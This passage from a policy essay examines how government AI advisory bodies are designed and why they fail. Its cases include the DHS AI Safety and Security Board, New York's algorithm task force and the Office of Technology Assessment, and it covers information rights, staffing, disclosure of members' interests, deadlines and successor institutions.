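The rules for the Board strengthened the critics' case. The Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) exempted the Board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so it did not have to meet in public. The department also appointed members as representatives of outside interests rather than as special government employees, who are subject to federal conflict-of-interest law.

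Shepardson's *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board* reports that Alejandro Mayorkas, then the homeland security secretary, said it was "very important" to include AI's main developers because the Board would work on practical solutions. This is the best argument for such a board, since developers know how their models fail and infrastructure companies know what a failure would do to a pipeline or an airport. But the chief executives on the Board were an odd choice if Mayorkas mainly wanted practical knowledge of infrastructure. Ten of the 13 ran technology companies, and the other three ran an airline, an oil company and a defence manufacturer. None ran an electricity or water company.

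The Board's main product was a framework that the department released in November 2024. According to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*, it proposed voluntary responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector. The framework doesn't show whether industry captured the Board, because an independent board might also have recommended voluntary measures, since the department had no general power to regulate AI developers. The evidence of industry influence is stronger for the EU's ethics guidelines, because a member described how the "red lines" disappeared from the draft.

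### Advice that goes out of date

WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024) reports that the department intended its framework to be a "living document". But less than four months after its release, the experts on the Board who had helped write it lost the job of revising it. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) records that the new administration abolished the Board and seven other bodies on 7 March 2025.

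Members of New York's task force disagreed about how detailed their advice should be. Some wanted to list what agencies should report about each system, including its technical features and any evaluation results. Others feared this would suggest more certainty than they had, and wanted the advice to cover tools that did not yet exist. The final report stayed general, which made it less likely to go out of date but also less useful to an agency deciding what to do next.

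One reply is that advice can be useful even if parts of it soon go out of date, as long as a named office updates the technical details. The office must still exist when those details change for this to work.

### Losing the institution

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to provide early warning of technology's good and bad effects. Representative Chuck Mosher, a supporter, complained that legislators were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts in executive agencies. Unlike a task force, the Office was permanent, and it had powers that most task forces lack. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* explains that executive agencies had to give the Office the information it requested. The Office's governing board, which had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats from each chamber, could issue subpoenas.

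The Office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents over more than two decades. It explained the choices available to Congress without recommending one. In 1983, for example, it reported that research had not established that lie detectors were a valid way to screen employees. Five years later Congress banned most private employers from using them for that purpose.

In 1995 a new Republican majority ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment as part of a wider effort to shrink the government. This saved little money, since the Office's last full budget was $21.3 million, about 0.001 per cent of federal spending. Critics mainly argued that the Office duplicated other agencies' work. They also said that its reports came too slowly for legislators, that some were biased, and that it served only a narrow group in Congress. The Senate Republican Policy Committee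 said that many of its duties could "probably be picked up by the Congressional Research Service", according to the Office's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*.

Others slowly picked up some of the work. GAO began producing technology assessments in 2002, at Congress's direction, and had completed 16 by the end of 2019. That count isn't directly comparable with the Office's 750 documents, because many of those were short papers. In 2019 GAO created a science and technology office with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140. The old Office had a limit of 143 employees in its last decade. By this rough measure, Congress took 24 years to plan a replacement of about the same size, although GAO's analysts also had other duties.

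The law that created the Office is still in force, so Congress could revive the Office by funding it. The House voted for $6 million in 2019, but the final budget did not include the money. The Office's bipartisan board and legal powers did not protect it once most legislators thought they could manage without it.

The homeland security department's advisers were even easier to remove. On 20 January 2025 the acting secretary dismissed everyone on the department's advisory committees. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quoted a spokesperson saying the department would no longer tolerate committees that "push agendas that attempt to undermine its national security mission". One of those panels, the Cyber Safety Review Board, had been investigating Chinese hackers' break-ins at American telephone companies.

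In a 2025 letter, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee accepted that every president may choose his own advisers, but objected that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had no replacements ready for those it dismissed. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a former member of the department's committees predicted that new ones would tell Trump what he wanted to hear. A government should be able to close panels that have finished their work or become useless. But if it dismisses experts for giving unwelcome advice, their successors have a reason to withhold such advice.

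### Choosing a purpose, members and staff

Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, sets out three choices for anyone designing an AI institution: its *purpose*, meaning what it is supposed to do; its *geography*, meaning who belongs to it and where its authority applies; and its *capacity*, meaning its people and infrastructure. She describes four possible roles:

- A **coordinator** helps organisations align their work and avoid duplication.
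- An **analyser** gathers information and draws conclusions from it.
- A **developer** turns those conclusions into proposals that a government can carry out.
- An **investigator** checks whether companies or public bodies follow the rules.

New York's law gave the task force the developer's job of designing procedures before anyone had done the analyser's job of finding out which systems the city used. Stix also warns that an analyser using private information depends on whoever supplies it, and that the work is harder if the supplier also commissioned the study, as the city did in New York. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has parts of all four roles, so companies may struggle to tell whether they are giving information to a colleague or an investigator.

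Stix uses examples and argument to support the framework, but does not test which institutions work best. The framework is a useful checklist, but evidence for particular design choices has to come from cases.

There is a strong case for giving task forces a *right to information*. The lack of one held New York's members back for most of their time, while the Office of Technology Assessment could require federal agencies to answer. The Office also had far more money and staff, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, experts cannot assess a system they know almost nothing about. Richardson recommends letting a task force request information about every system, with no special exemptions, and choose representative examples to study closely. For frontier AI, the right would have to cover private companies, and legislators would have to set a penalty for refusing.

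That right is of little use without *technical staff* who can understand the answers. New York's 20 members and chairs were all volunteers with other jobs, although city employees supported them. Richardson wanted money to hire independent experts and to pay members whose employers did not cover their time. The Office of Technology Assessment combined permanent employees with outside contractors, so it could keep its experience and hire specialists for new subjects. Britain's AI Security Institute shows the value of staff who can run their own tests, but such a team costs many times as much as an ordinary commission.

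*Disclosing members' interests* adds little when a conflict is already well known. The most obvious conflict on the homeland security board was Altman's, and the public already knew he ran OpenAI. Disclosure is more useful for a professor with company shares or a consultant with an unfamiliar client. Executives with an obvious stake should give evidence without joining the panel. Otherwise a task force can end up letting companies choose the standards for judging themselves, one of the five traps Vinh Nguyen described for the White House body.

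*Published reports* let others use the work even if the government ignores it or closes the body. More than 100,000 pages of the Office of Technology Assessment's work went online after it closed, and governments abroad widely copied its approach. The Pentagon classified Willis Ware's report on computer security, which for years kept the public from using it. A secret appendix can protect a company's code or details of a dangerous weakness while the main conclusions are published.

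A deadline makes it harder for a task force to study a subject endlessly, but it doesn't guarantee a useful result. New York's task force reported 18 months after the mayor convened it, but left much of its subject unexamined. A deadline can also help an agency that wants to hide something, because the agency only has to stall until time runs out. A task force could reduce this risk by publishing an interim list of requests that officials or companies have not answered.

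Once a task force has reported, a *duty to respond* prevents ministers from silently ignoring its advice. New York's law reasonably did not require the city to follow the advice, since elected officials should make the final decision, but it could have required the mayor to answer each recommendation within 90 days, give reasons for rejecting any, and name an official to carry out the rest. As the British inquiries showed, ministers may still give a vague answer, or accept advice and never carry it out. Regular public progress reports, like those on the Solarium Commission's recommendations, would make broken promises easier to notice.

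Finally, a *named successor* gives someone the job of continuing the work. StateScoop reported that New York's mayor created an algorithms management and policy officer when he released the report. But the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019) noted that the officer had no allotted budget and no guarantee of a full list of systems, so the post might merely placate the public. Britain's taskforce did better because the institute that followed it kept its researchers, money and working relationships with developers. A successor with no staff or access is likely to repeat the original body's problems.

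### Which features conflict?

Wide consultation takes time. Stix notes that a body with more members may take longer to reach a common understanding before it can act. New York's task force made slow progress and still drew complaints about too little consultation. It collected more than 400 recommendations but did not hold its first public forum until almost a year after it began. Richardson reports that officials cut the public's time at that forum by 30 minutes, and that the task force did not advertise later community meetings on its website. California's working group balanced speed and consultation better by publishing a draft for comment, so people could respond to a specific proposal while there was still time to change it.

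Consensus can also make advice vague. Some members of New York's task force wanted the new central office to have enforcement powers, but others disagreed, so the report recommended only the functions they all supported. The task force could have described the stronger option and recorded who supported it. Britain's embryo research committee published its members' dissents and still gave Parliament a precise proposal to debate, a 14-day limit on embryo research.

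A developer may share more about an unreleased model if a task force's testers promise not to publish what they learn, but outsiders then cannot judge whether the testers did their job well. A reasonable compromise is to publish the test methods straight away and the results after the developer has fixed any dangerous weakness. The task force should agree in advance on a deadline for publishing the results, since a developer could otherwise keep an embarrassing result secret by leaving the problem unfixed.

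The hardest conflict is between independence and influence. Stix argues that an analyser gains power when decision-makers are likely to adopt its work, which also gives them more reason to control it. A body close to a president or prime minister can get quick decisions, but the same leader can replace its staff or close it. A law can make closure harder, though Congress shut down the Office of Technology Assessment by ending its funding. Fixed funding for several years, members chosen by more than one branch of government, and reports that several committees rely on would offer more protection. These protections would also make a bad institution harder to reform, and Stix warns that new institutions are difficult to change. A temporary task force is therefore a sensible way to test a design, provided the law creating it specifies who will receive its staff, records and unfinished work if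 it succeeds.
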